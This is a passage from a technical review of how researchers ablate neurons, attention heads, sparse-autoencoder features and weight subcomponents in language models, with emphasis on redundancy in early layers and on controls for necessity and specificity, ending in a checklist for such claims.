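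Mixtral's early layers contributed to all the tasks, which covered arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. In layers 0–5, the experts that mattered for one task mostly mattered for the others too, while later experts were more specialised. Removing one expert from the first layer cut the average accuracy of 87.8% by 16%, while removing the other seven made no significant difference. This supports the earlier finding that early MLP blocks are important as a whole, but each expert contains thousands of neurons, and the results don't show which of them matter.

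Shapley values can still produce a better ranking than gradients. In an image classifier studied in *Neuron Shapley* (2020), removing the ten units with the highest Shapley values for the class "carousel" reduced accuracy on that class to 20%, compared with 64% after removing ten units chosen by a gradient-based method that used a similar amount of computation.

### An early neuron with a backup

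The six neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B prefer a vowel after "an" are a real example of redundancy. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of these neurons on 100 prompts. They kept the other MLP neurons in the same six layers at zero throughout, except for a few that are always active. The table shows the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

| Neurons of the group left intact | Mean KL divergence |
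|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except the layer 5 and layer 14 neurons | 0.65 |
| Only the layer 5 and layer 14 neurons | 0.07 |
| Only the layer 14 neuron | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing the layer 5 neuron from the full group raises the divergence by at most 0.01, but removing it when the layer 14 neuron is already missing raises the divergence by about 0.6. So removing an early neuron alone can have almost no effect even if that neuron is an effective backup for a later one.

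Some groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Choosing the group

Shilov and colleagues already knew which six neurons to combine. Without that knowledge, testing every pair among the early neurons of Llama-3.1-8B would take 6.6 billion runs per prompt, or about two years at 100 runs per second. Sajjad and colleagues note that searching groups of every size is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore need a rule for choosing groups, and that rule can partly determine the result.

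The simplest rule is to group neurons by layer. This works poorly if the backups are in other layers, as they are for the six "an" neurons. Ablating one layer at a time would remove only one of the six each time, along with thousands of unrelated neurons. Grouping neurons at random requires no assumption about which ones work together. Mishra found that the scores of random groups of 100 were repeatable, but a repeatable score doesn't show what the neurons in a group have in common.

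Another rule is to group neurons that are active together. In early layers, this tends to produce groups whose neurons respond to the same word, so the finding that a group "represents" that word comes partly from how the researcher chose the group. Neurons that fire together may also write opposing vectors, so their effects can cancel when the researcher ablates the group.

Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, tried a version of this rule that favours neurons with correlated activations but unrelated output weights. That makes it likely to separate neurons that back each other up by writing the same vector. They also tried scoring each pair by

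joint effect − effect of A alone − effect of B alone,

where an effect is the fall in output after ablation. They call a positive score synergy and a negative one redundancy. For the neurons in the first table, the labels are the wrong way round: the pair in which either is enough scores +1, and the pair in which both are needed scores −1. Some of the groups they describe as cooperating may therefore consist of backups.

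Chowdhury and colleagues found that their groups had more synergy than groups from ordinary clustering, and that ablating them did three to five times as much damage on new kinds of data. But they studied only layers 7–14 of three models fine-tuned to rank search results. They also measured each pair's effect immediately after its own layer, before any later block had processed it, which would miss most of what an early neuron does.

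Grouping neurons by activation multiplied by gradient takes the output into account. In a comparison by Shilov and colleagues, these groups partly explained 9.9% of prompts, while groups based on activation alone partly explained only 2.5–2.7%. Shuffling neurons between groups, while keeping each group's size and layers, gave 2.9%. A prompt counted as partly explained if three conditions held in at least one layer: removing the group changed the prediction, keeping only the group and the always-active neurons preserved it, and removing the group along with all the layer's other neurons changed it.

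Gradient scores can miss redundant neurons, as with the twenty neurons, and such neurons are often the reason for ablating a group. The "an" neurons evidently still had enough influence on some prompts for the search to find them.

Shilov and colleagues took the five highest-scoring neurons from every layer, so their search included early neurons even if these scored far lower than late ones. The presence of early neurons is therefore less informative than the differences between behaviours. The groups for completing a word from its first piece had more neurons in layer 0 than in any other layer, which fits the evidence that early layers combine word pieces. The groups for grammar were mostly in layer 18 and above.

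One group of nine neurons, all in layers 0–6, detects the plural ending "-s". On the prompt "Finally, some NGOs", ablating these neurons changed the most likely next word from "are" to "leaders", as if the noun were singular. This is good evidence that a small early group can have a specific effect. But the researchers attributed and ablated neurons only at the last token, so they would have missed early neurons that matter at earlier positions.

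### Learned masks and bigram subnetworks

Researchers can train a mask that selects a whole set of units instead of scoring each unit separately. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) used masks to find the parts of a model that can make bigram predictions, which predict the next token from the current token alone. For example, a bigram prediction after "New" gives "York" a high probability, whatever came before "New".

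Their mask covers individual weights, not neurons. Each weight has a trainable number, which a smooth function turns into a value between 0 and 1. The training loss is

difference from the bigram predictions + λ × average mask value,

so a larger λ favours a smaller subnetwork. During training, the function becomes steeper until nearly every mask value is close to 0 or 1. Chang and Bergen then set all the weights outside the mask to zero, except for those in the token embeddings, the unembedding matrix and the normalisation layers.

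In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those the mask covered, was enough to approximate bigram predictions. Its losses on individual tokens correlated at 0.959 with those of a bigram model, compared with 0.632 for the full model. The first MLP block contained more of the selected weights than any other block.

Chang and Bergen removed these weights from the intact language model to test whether it needs them. The loss rose sharply, and the generated text repeated a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights, distributed across the model's blocks in the same way, had almost no effect. Removing a slightly larger subnetwork, trained to preserve the model's full predictions as well as possible, did about as much damage as removing the original set of weights.

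These results show that a small set of weights, many of them in the first MLP block, is important for language modelling, but they don't identify important neurons. The first MLP block of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons with 4,096 weights each. Even if all of the selected weights were in that block and divided evenly among its neurons, each neuron would have only 168 of them. The mask could therefore include some weights from every neuron without including all the weights of any neuron.

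It is also unclear how far the mask reveals a mechanism that the model learned. Chang and Bergen replaced all of Pythia 1B's trained weights with random ones, except the token embeddings and unembeddings. They still found a subnetwork whose losses correlated with a bigram model's at 0.986, compared with the 0.987 they reached in the trained model without a size penalty. The concentration in the first MLP block was also present before training. Chang and Bergen suggest that larger gradients in early layers might contribute to it.

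The ablation test is therefore stronger evidence than the search. It shows that the selected weights matter to the trained model. It doesn't show that the full model makes a bigram prediction in its first layer and then refines it. Chang and Bergen don't claim that the model does this, and they note that other weights might be able to produce the same predictions.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

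Combining neurons deals with redundancy, but each neuron in the group may still take part in many unrelated features. Sparse autoencoders try to give each feature its own unit. An autoencoder is a separate network that copies an activation vector x through a wide hidden layer:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f is the list of feature activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that training rewards both accurate reconstruction and sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. The list f can be much longer than x, so "social security" can have its own feature even if the model spreads the phrase over twenty neurons.

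To ablate feature i, a researcher subtracts fᵢ wᵢ from the activations, where wᵢ is the feature's column of W_dec. If the feature captures the combined output of all twenty neurons, this removes the whole signal in one step. A large effect shows that later layers use that direction, but not which neurons produced it. Other layers may also write the same information again.

The reconstruction is never perfect, so the researcher has to decide whether to keep the error, x − x̂. Keeping it leaves the model's predictions unchanged before any ablation, but the error may contain some of what produces the behaviour under study. Discarding it means measuring every effect in a less accurate model.

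Reconstruction error can change the loss far more than ablating a single neuron does. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), replacing activations with their reconstruction raised the loss of Llama-3.1-8B by 0.089, about 3,700 times the median single-neuron effect Mishra measured in a smaller Qwen model. Across nine models, the increase ranged from 0.080 to 0.238. Handling the activations' main direction of variation separately reduced the increase by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The error is present both with and without the feature, so a small difference between the two can still be measurable, but it may not match the feature's effect in the original model.

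Researchers often report reconstruction quality as a percentage of the loss recovered. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines this as 1 if the loss matches the original model's and 0 if it is no better than setting all the activations to zero. The score can make a reconstruction look better than it is because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much. If zeroing raises the loss by 10, a score of 98.2% still leaves an increase of 0.18. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that score for an autoencoder with 16 million features in GPT-4, but the resulting loss was what a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute would achieve.

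Some of the error may be easy to correct. Karvonen (2025, *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*) found that several kinds of brief fine-tuning reduced the added loss by similar amounts, but that their benefits were not additive. He takes this to mean that they fix the same problem. However, fine-tuning gave mixed results on other tests of the autoencoders.

The error also complicates comparisons with neurons. *RelP* (2025), which introduced relevance patching, tested subject-verb agreement and confirmed an earlier finding that removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupts the model. Removing the error terms from attention and MLP outputs does less damage. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) cautions that an error term cannot fairly count as one unit alongside a neuron, because it is a vector that may contain many features. People in that study rated the features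 as much easier to interpret than neurons, but Arora and colleagues later found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of features.

A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of copying the block's activations. It does this through a wide, sparse hidden layer. Ablating one of its features removes that feature's contribution to the predicted output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the outputs of several later MLP blocks, so one ablation can remove a signal that the model writes more than once.

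Transcoders, like autoencoders, address superposition by having more features than the block has neurons. But a transcoder is a new computation trained to give results similar to the block's, and a feature's effect in it may not correspond to anything in the original block. Both methods can also split one broad feature into several narrow ones as the dictionary of features grows. Ablating one narrow feature then removes only part of the signal, much like ablating one neuron. For early layers, reconstruction error is also a concern because it passes through nearly all of the model's blocks, which may enlarge it.

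### Parameter decomposition

A newer approach divides up the model's own weights. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each subcomponent responds to its input along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. A neuron's output weights are a special case, where v is the activation of that neuron alone. Other subcomponents can combine many neurons. The matrix can also have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so features in superposition can have separate subcomponents.

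Ablating a subcomponent means subtracting uvᵀ from the matrix at a given token. Braun and colleagues point out that this avoids choosing a replacement value for an activation. But it can still remove a constant offset, as zero ablation does. One subcomponent in their model seems to act mainly as a constant bias, and ablating it almost destroyed the prediction they were studying, probably because the subcomponent sets the usual size of later activations.

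They train a second network to estimate which subcomponents the model needs at each token. To check its estimates, they remove the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents, wholly or partly, in many combinations. Some combinations are random, and an optimisation procedure chooses others to change the model's output as much as possible. The training penalises any change in the output.

This method handles two opposing subcomponents correctly. Removing only one would change the output, even though removing both would not, so the method has to treat both as necessary. It is less suited to finding backups. If either of two subcomponents is enough, the optimal solution is to mark one as necessary and the other as unnecessary, even though the second could replace the first.

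Braun and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The table covers the attention and MLP matrices together. A subcomponent counts as in use if the model needs it at least occasionally.

| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Needed at an average token | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
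| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |

Layer 0, the first of this model's four layers, has the most subcomponents, but each is needed only about half as often as one in layer 3. This fits the view that early layers contain many parts specific to particular words or phrases. The effects of such parts tend to look small when averaged over ordinary text.

The decomposition also doesn't reproduce the original model exactly. The original model's loss was 2.71, and it rose to 2.72 with all subcomponents present but the remainder removed. Randomly removing part of the unnecessary subcomponents gave 2.84, and keeping only those with an estimated importance above 0.5 gave 3.02. Combinations of removals optimised to damage the model were much worse, with a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 25.3 after 160. Some sets of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents therefore can't be removed together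 without severely damaging the model.

Individual subcomponents can have large effects. In the prompt "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Ablating one subcomponent in layer 3 reduced this to 0.158, ablating one in layer 2 reduced it to 0.243, and ablating both reduced it to 0.046. Whether the two appear redundant depends on how the effect is measured. The joint ablation lowers the probability by 0.501, less than the 0.693 sum of the separate falls, so the pair looks more like two neurons that are both needed. But it raises the loss by 2.48, more than the 2.05 sum of the separate rises, so by that measure the pair looks more like two neurons that back each other up.

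In another example, the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues trained a mask to keep as few subcomponents as possible while preserving this prediction. The mask kept six, two of them in layer 0, and the probability rose to 0.895. One of the layer 0 subcomponents responds to female names and words about women, but also to scientific text, so it does not represent a single clear feature.

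The six subcomponents do not fully explain the prediction. When the researchers partly restored the other subcomponents in the most damaging combination they could find, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. They then trained a mask to withstand such combinations. It kept 150 subcomponents, but the worst combination they found still reduced the probability to 0.443. They argue that learned masks in general are likely to make circuits look too small. Their argument also applies to Chang and Bergen's search, because it tested each subnetwork with all the other masked weights set to exactly zero.

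## Checking that the neurons found matter for this behaviour

Ablating neurons can change a model's output even if they have little to do with the behaviour being studied. They may matter for nearly everything the model does, or ablating random neurons from the same layers might have done as much damage. Linking the neurons to a particular behaviour therefore takes more tests. The effect should also appear on held-out inputs, which were not used to choose the neurons. It should be larger than the effect of ablating comparable neurons, and performance on other tasks should drop little. If the claim is that a set of neurons produces the behaviour, the model should still show that behaviour when everything outside the set is ablated.

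### Necessity, specificity, faithfulness and completeness

A set of neurons is necessary if the behaviour suffers without it. Removing almost any neurons does some damage, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares the set with a random set of the same size:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the chosen set) / accuracy of the intact model.

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time when intact, 76% without the random neurons, and 36% without the chosen ones. Necessity is then 0.5.

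A set is specific if it matters more for its own task than sets found for other tasks do. The same study measures this by

specificity gap = drop on a task without its own set − average drop on that task without another task's set.

If ablating a task's own set of neurons lowers its accuracy by 44 points, and ablating the other tasks' sets lowers it by an average of 14, the gap is 30 points.

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that a set can produce alone. For an output measure m, such as logit difference, the usual formula is

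faithfulness = (m with only the set − m with no neurons) / (m with all neurons − m with no neurons).

A set is complete if the neurons outside it can't produce the behaviour. To test this, the researcher ablates the set and computes the faithfulness of the remaining neurons, which should be close to zero. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the full model, 0.2 with all neurons ablated, and 2.6 with only the set intact. The set's faithfulness is then 0.86. If the logit difference is still 1.6 when only the set is ablated, the remaining neurons score 0.5, so the set is faithful but far from complete.

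When neurons are sufficient for a behaviour but not necessary, the cause is often that other neurons act as backups. Six neurons make Llama-3.1-8B prefer a vowel after "an". The two in layers 5 and 14 are almost enough to produce this preference by themselves, but the other four can produce most of it without them. A single neuron can rarely reproduce a behaviour by itself, so claims about one neuron usually depend on showing that it is necessary for the behaviour and specific to it.

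### An audit of attention heads in GPT-2

The best example of careful controls is a study of attention heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zeroed each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small on a copying task. The model reads four random words, a full stop, then the first three words again, and should predict the fourth. Huang used 100 examples to choose the five heads with the largest effects, and another 100 to test them.

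The code that Huang audited contained an error. An attention block joins the outputs of its 12 heads into a vector of 768 numbers, 64 from each head, and multiplies this vector by a matrix that mixes them. To remove one head, the code should have zeroed that head's 64 numbers before the multiplication. It zeroed 64 numbers of the result instead, which removed a small part of every head's contribution. The vector has 768 entries both before and after the multiplication, so the program ran normally. The effects it measured correlated at only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of top five heads had none in common.

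The output measure was another possible source of error. GPT-2 copied the right word 99.5% of the time but got none of 200 simple additions right. Accuracy on addition could not fall, and accuracy on copying could stay the same even if the model became less confident. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which can fall in both cases.

Huang compared the chosen heads with two kinds of control, each drawn 1,000 times. Each random control was any five heads in the model. Each layer-matched control had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen five, but excluded the chosen heads. Three of the five were in layer 0, so without this rule a chosen head could have ended up in its own control group.

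| Heads | Average fall in log-probability on held-out examples | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen five | 0.412 | |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A fall of 0.412 cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. None of the control sets had an effect this large. These figures are averages of single-head effects, so the controls needed no extra runs, but they don't measure the effect of removing all five heads at once.

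The evidence for specificity was much weaker. The heads' effect on copying was only 0.139 larger than their effect on addition, which implies that they lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27. About 8% of random sets favoured copying at least as strongly. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. The chosen heads did pass this test in DistilGPT2, a smaller model. Addition is also a poor comparison task because the model never gets the answers right, so a change in their probability is hard to interpret.

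### Applying the controls to neurons

The same coding error can happen with neurons, because the down-projection mixes their activations just as the output matrix mixes heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, each MLP block has 14,336 neurons, but its output has 4,096 entries. Code that tries to ablate neuron 500 by overwriting entry 500 of the output will run, but every neuron in the layer contributes to that entry. A simple check is to compare the block's output before and after the ablation. In the standard design, it should change by (ã − a) v, apart from rounding error.

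Layer-matched controls also need more care with neurons. In some layers of OPT-66B, most neurons are dead, so ablating a random neuron from one of those layers would probably have no effect. Almost any active neuron would look important by comparison. A fairer control is a neuron in the same layer that fires about as strongly on the same tokens and has output weights of similar size.

Many studies use simpler controls. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) zeroed attention and MLP units that responded to grammatical sentences in small bilingual models. This lowered accuracy on a grammar test by up to 3%, while zeroing an equal number of random units lowered it by less than 1%. The grammar units were most common in the middle layers or, when a translation came before the sentence, in the last layers. If the random units were spread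 evenly across layers, some of the difference could come from which layers the zeroed units were in.

### Separating the word from the task

Ablating an early neuron can damage a behaviour much more than ablating layer-matched controls does, even if the neuron is not specific to that behaviour. Early layers identify words, and every later task that involves a word depends on this. A neuron that helps the model recognise "parents" helps it choose "are" after "The parents", but also helps it translate the word or answer a question about families.

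The choice of comparison tasks can hide this. If none of them contains the word "parents", the neuron will appear to be specific to subject-verb agreement. A better test varies the word and the task separately. The table shows the results we would expect in an ideal case.

| Prompts | Ablating a neuron that recognises "parents" | Ablating a neuron that handles agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement after "parents" | Damage | Damage |
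| Agreement after other nouns | No damage | Damage |
| Other tasks with "parents" | Damage | No damage |

The Barack Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B passes half of this test because it is specific to a person, but not to any one fact about him. The athlete study in Pythia 2.8B may be a counterexample, because early neurons had almost uncorrelated effects on different facts about Michael Jordan. However, many of those effects may have been too small to measure.

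Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used a similar crossed design to separate words from their meanings. They took 407 words with two distinct senses, such as "bank", and compared the activations of MLP neurons in pairs of sentences. With S for the average similarity of the activations, their measure is

R = [S(same word, different meaning) − S(different word, same meaning)] / [S(same word, same meaning) − S(different word, different meaning)].

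If R is positive, sharing a word makes the activations more similar than sharing a meaning does.

R was positive in every layer tested and highest in the first. In Pythia-12B, it fell from 0.91 in layer 0 to 0.29 in layer 35. In Llama-2-13B, it fell from 0.91 in layer 0 to 0.26 in layer 10, rose to 0.48 by layer 20, and fell back to 0.26 in the last layer. This fits the idea that the earliest neurons respond mainly to particular words. But much of the pattern comes from the word embeddings, where R is already 0.89 in Pythia-12B and 0.82 in Llama-2-13B.

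Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for neurons that respond differently to a word's two senses. In GPT-2, they mean-ablated 142 neurons at a time at the position of the word, across all layers. They matched the comparison groups by the number of neurons in each layer. The table shows the average change in perplexity over 53 words.

| Neurons ablated | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
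| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Similar response to both senses | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for sense B is fairly strong, but the one for sense A is not. Ablating random neurons changed perplexity on the sense A sentences more than ablating the neurons selective for sense A did, although in the opposite direction. The ablations also barely changed the whole output distribution, with a KL divergence of about 0.0001 to 0.001. In models of 12 to 13 billion parameters, ablating the selective neurons had only 1.2–2.1 times the effect of ablating the comparison groups.

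Some of the selective neurons may be false discoveries. Ait Hou and Hwa counted a neuron as selective if its average activations for the two senses were more than two standard deviations apart. For some words they had only five sentences per sense. With that few, about 1.3% of neurons with no preference would pass the test by chance if activations are roughly normal, and fewer than 1% of neurons passed in every layer of GPT-2. With ten sentences per sense, about the average, the chance rate is only 0.03%, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the selective neurons. These ablations also covered all layers together, so they don't show whether early neurons can be selective for a sense.

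### Neuron circuits on six tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests large sets of neurons for necessity and specificity in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks are addition, true-or-false logic, completing a sentence with the right name, and three sets of multiple-choice questions. For each of 1,000 examples, the researchers used a gradient-based score to select the top 10% of neurons. A task's circuit is the set of neurons selected on at least half of its examples. They ablated each circuit on 200 new examples.

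| Selection method | Ablation | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Zero | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Integrated gradients | Mean | 0.49 | 36.1 |
| RelP | Zero | 0.50 | 26.8 |
| RelP | Mean | 0.45 | 30.7 |

Both kinds of ablation therefore lead to the same conclusion. The gap is somewhat larger with mean ablation, perhaps because the researchers averaged activations over prompts for the task they were testing, so the replacement values keep whatever those prompts have in common. The gap was only 0.7 to 6.9 points for circuits built from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, because nearly every task depends on the same MLP blocks.

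Ablation can harm other tasks even when the gap is positive. In Gemma 2 2B, addition and the multiple-choice tasks lost 26–31% of their accuracy when another task's neurons were ablated. The circuits in this model range from 173 to 6,874 neurons, and a large circuit can look specific to its task just because the other circuits are smaller. This effect should roughly cancel in the average over tasks, but it makes the gap for any one task less reliable.

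The rule for building circuits probably leaves out many early neurons. The median circuit contained only about 4% of the neurons selected on a given example. A neuron that responds to one name or number would be selected on a few examples and then dropped. This may be why ablating the neuron circuit for name completion didn't lower accuracy.

The researchers repeated this task in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Ablating the features shared between examples again left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples.

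The neurons found also depend on the scoring method. The circuits from integrated gradients and RelP shared only 16% of their combined neurons, although they were about equally necessary, so each method probably missed many neurons that matter. The random controls matched the circuits in size but not in layer, and the ablation results are not broken down by layer. The results therefore show that sets of neurons can be specific to a task, but they don't show whether this is true of early neurons.

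### Language neurons in early layers

The study by Han and colleagues is more informative about depth. They selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning. They then ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model did another.

Ablating neurons selected for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by an average of 20.4 points, but on other kinds of task by less than 0.5. These neurons are therefore more specific to language than to a single behaviour such as subject-verb agreement. Specificity also depended on how many neurons the researchers ablated. In Qwen2.5-32B, raising the share from 0.1% to 5% increased the average damage to other kinds of task from 2.0 to 16.6 points.

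Most of the selected neurons were in middle and late layers, and only the language tasks had selected neurons in early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that early layers parse the text and that later layers use the result for reasoning. This is plausible, but their method may also have missed early neurons that matter for reasoning, because it scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt.

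The prompts "Some customers know these" and "Some customers know this" differ only in their last word, so early neurons can respond to the difference directly. The last token of "132 − 129 =" is the equals sign, which is also the last token of the prompt it is compared with. Early neurons that recognise the numbers do so at earlier tokens, where the method doesn't score them.

The replacement value can also make early neurons look more specific than they are. Han and colleagues mainly used counterfactual patching, which has no effect on early neurons whose activations are the same in both prompts of a reasoning task. They repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B with other replacement values, which avoids this problem. The table shows the results for neurons selected on language tasks.

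| Replacement | Drop on other language tasks (points) | Drop on other kinds of task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 19.6 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Zero | 8.5 | 0.7 |

The neurons remain specific to language under all three methods, but the other two methods do less than half as much damage to language tasks as counterfactual patching, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. These figures combine neurons from all layers, so the early ones might be less specific than the rest. Ablating only the early language neurons, and comparing the effect with that of ablating equally active neurons in the same layers, would show whether they are.

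### A checklist for claims about early neurons

1. **Check what the code overwrites.** The code that Huang audited changed a part of every head instead of removing one, and it picked out five entirely different heads.
2. **Use an output measure that has room to change.** GPT-2's accuracy on addition was already 0%, so no ablation could lower it.
3. **Test the neuron at the token where it does its work.** Han and colleagues scored only the last token, where an early neuron that recognises an earlier number gets no credit.
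4. **Choose neurons on one set of inputs and test them on another.** With five sentences per sense, as for some words in Ait Hou and Hwa's study, more than 1% of neurons could look selective by chance.
5. **Compare the neuron with equally active neurons in the same layer.** In the word-sense study, random neurons changed perplexity on the sense A sentences more than the neurons selective for sense A did.
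6. **Vary the word and the task separately.** Huang's top heads for copying, four of them in the first two layers, also affected addition.
7. **For a set, test what the model can do without it.** Two scoring methods in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found largely different circuits that were about equally necessary, so neither circuit is likely to be complete.
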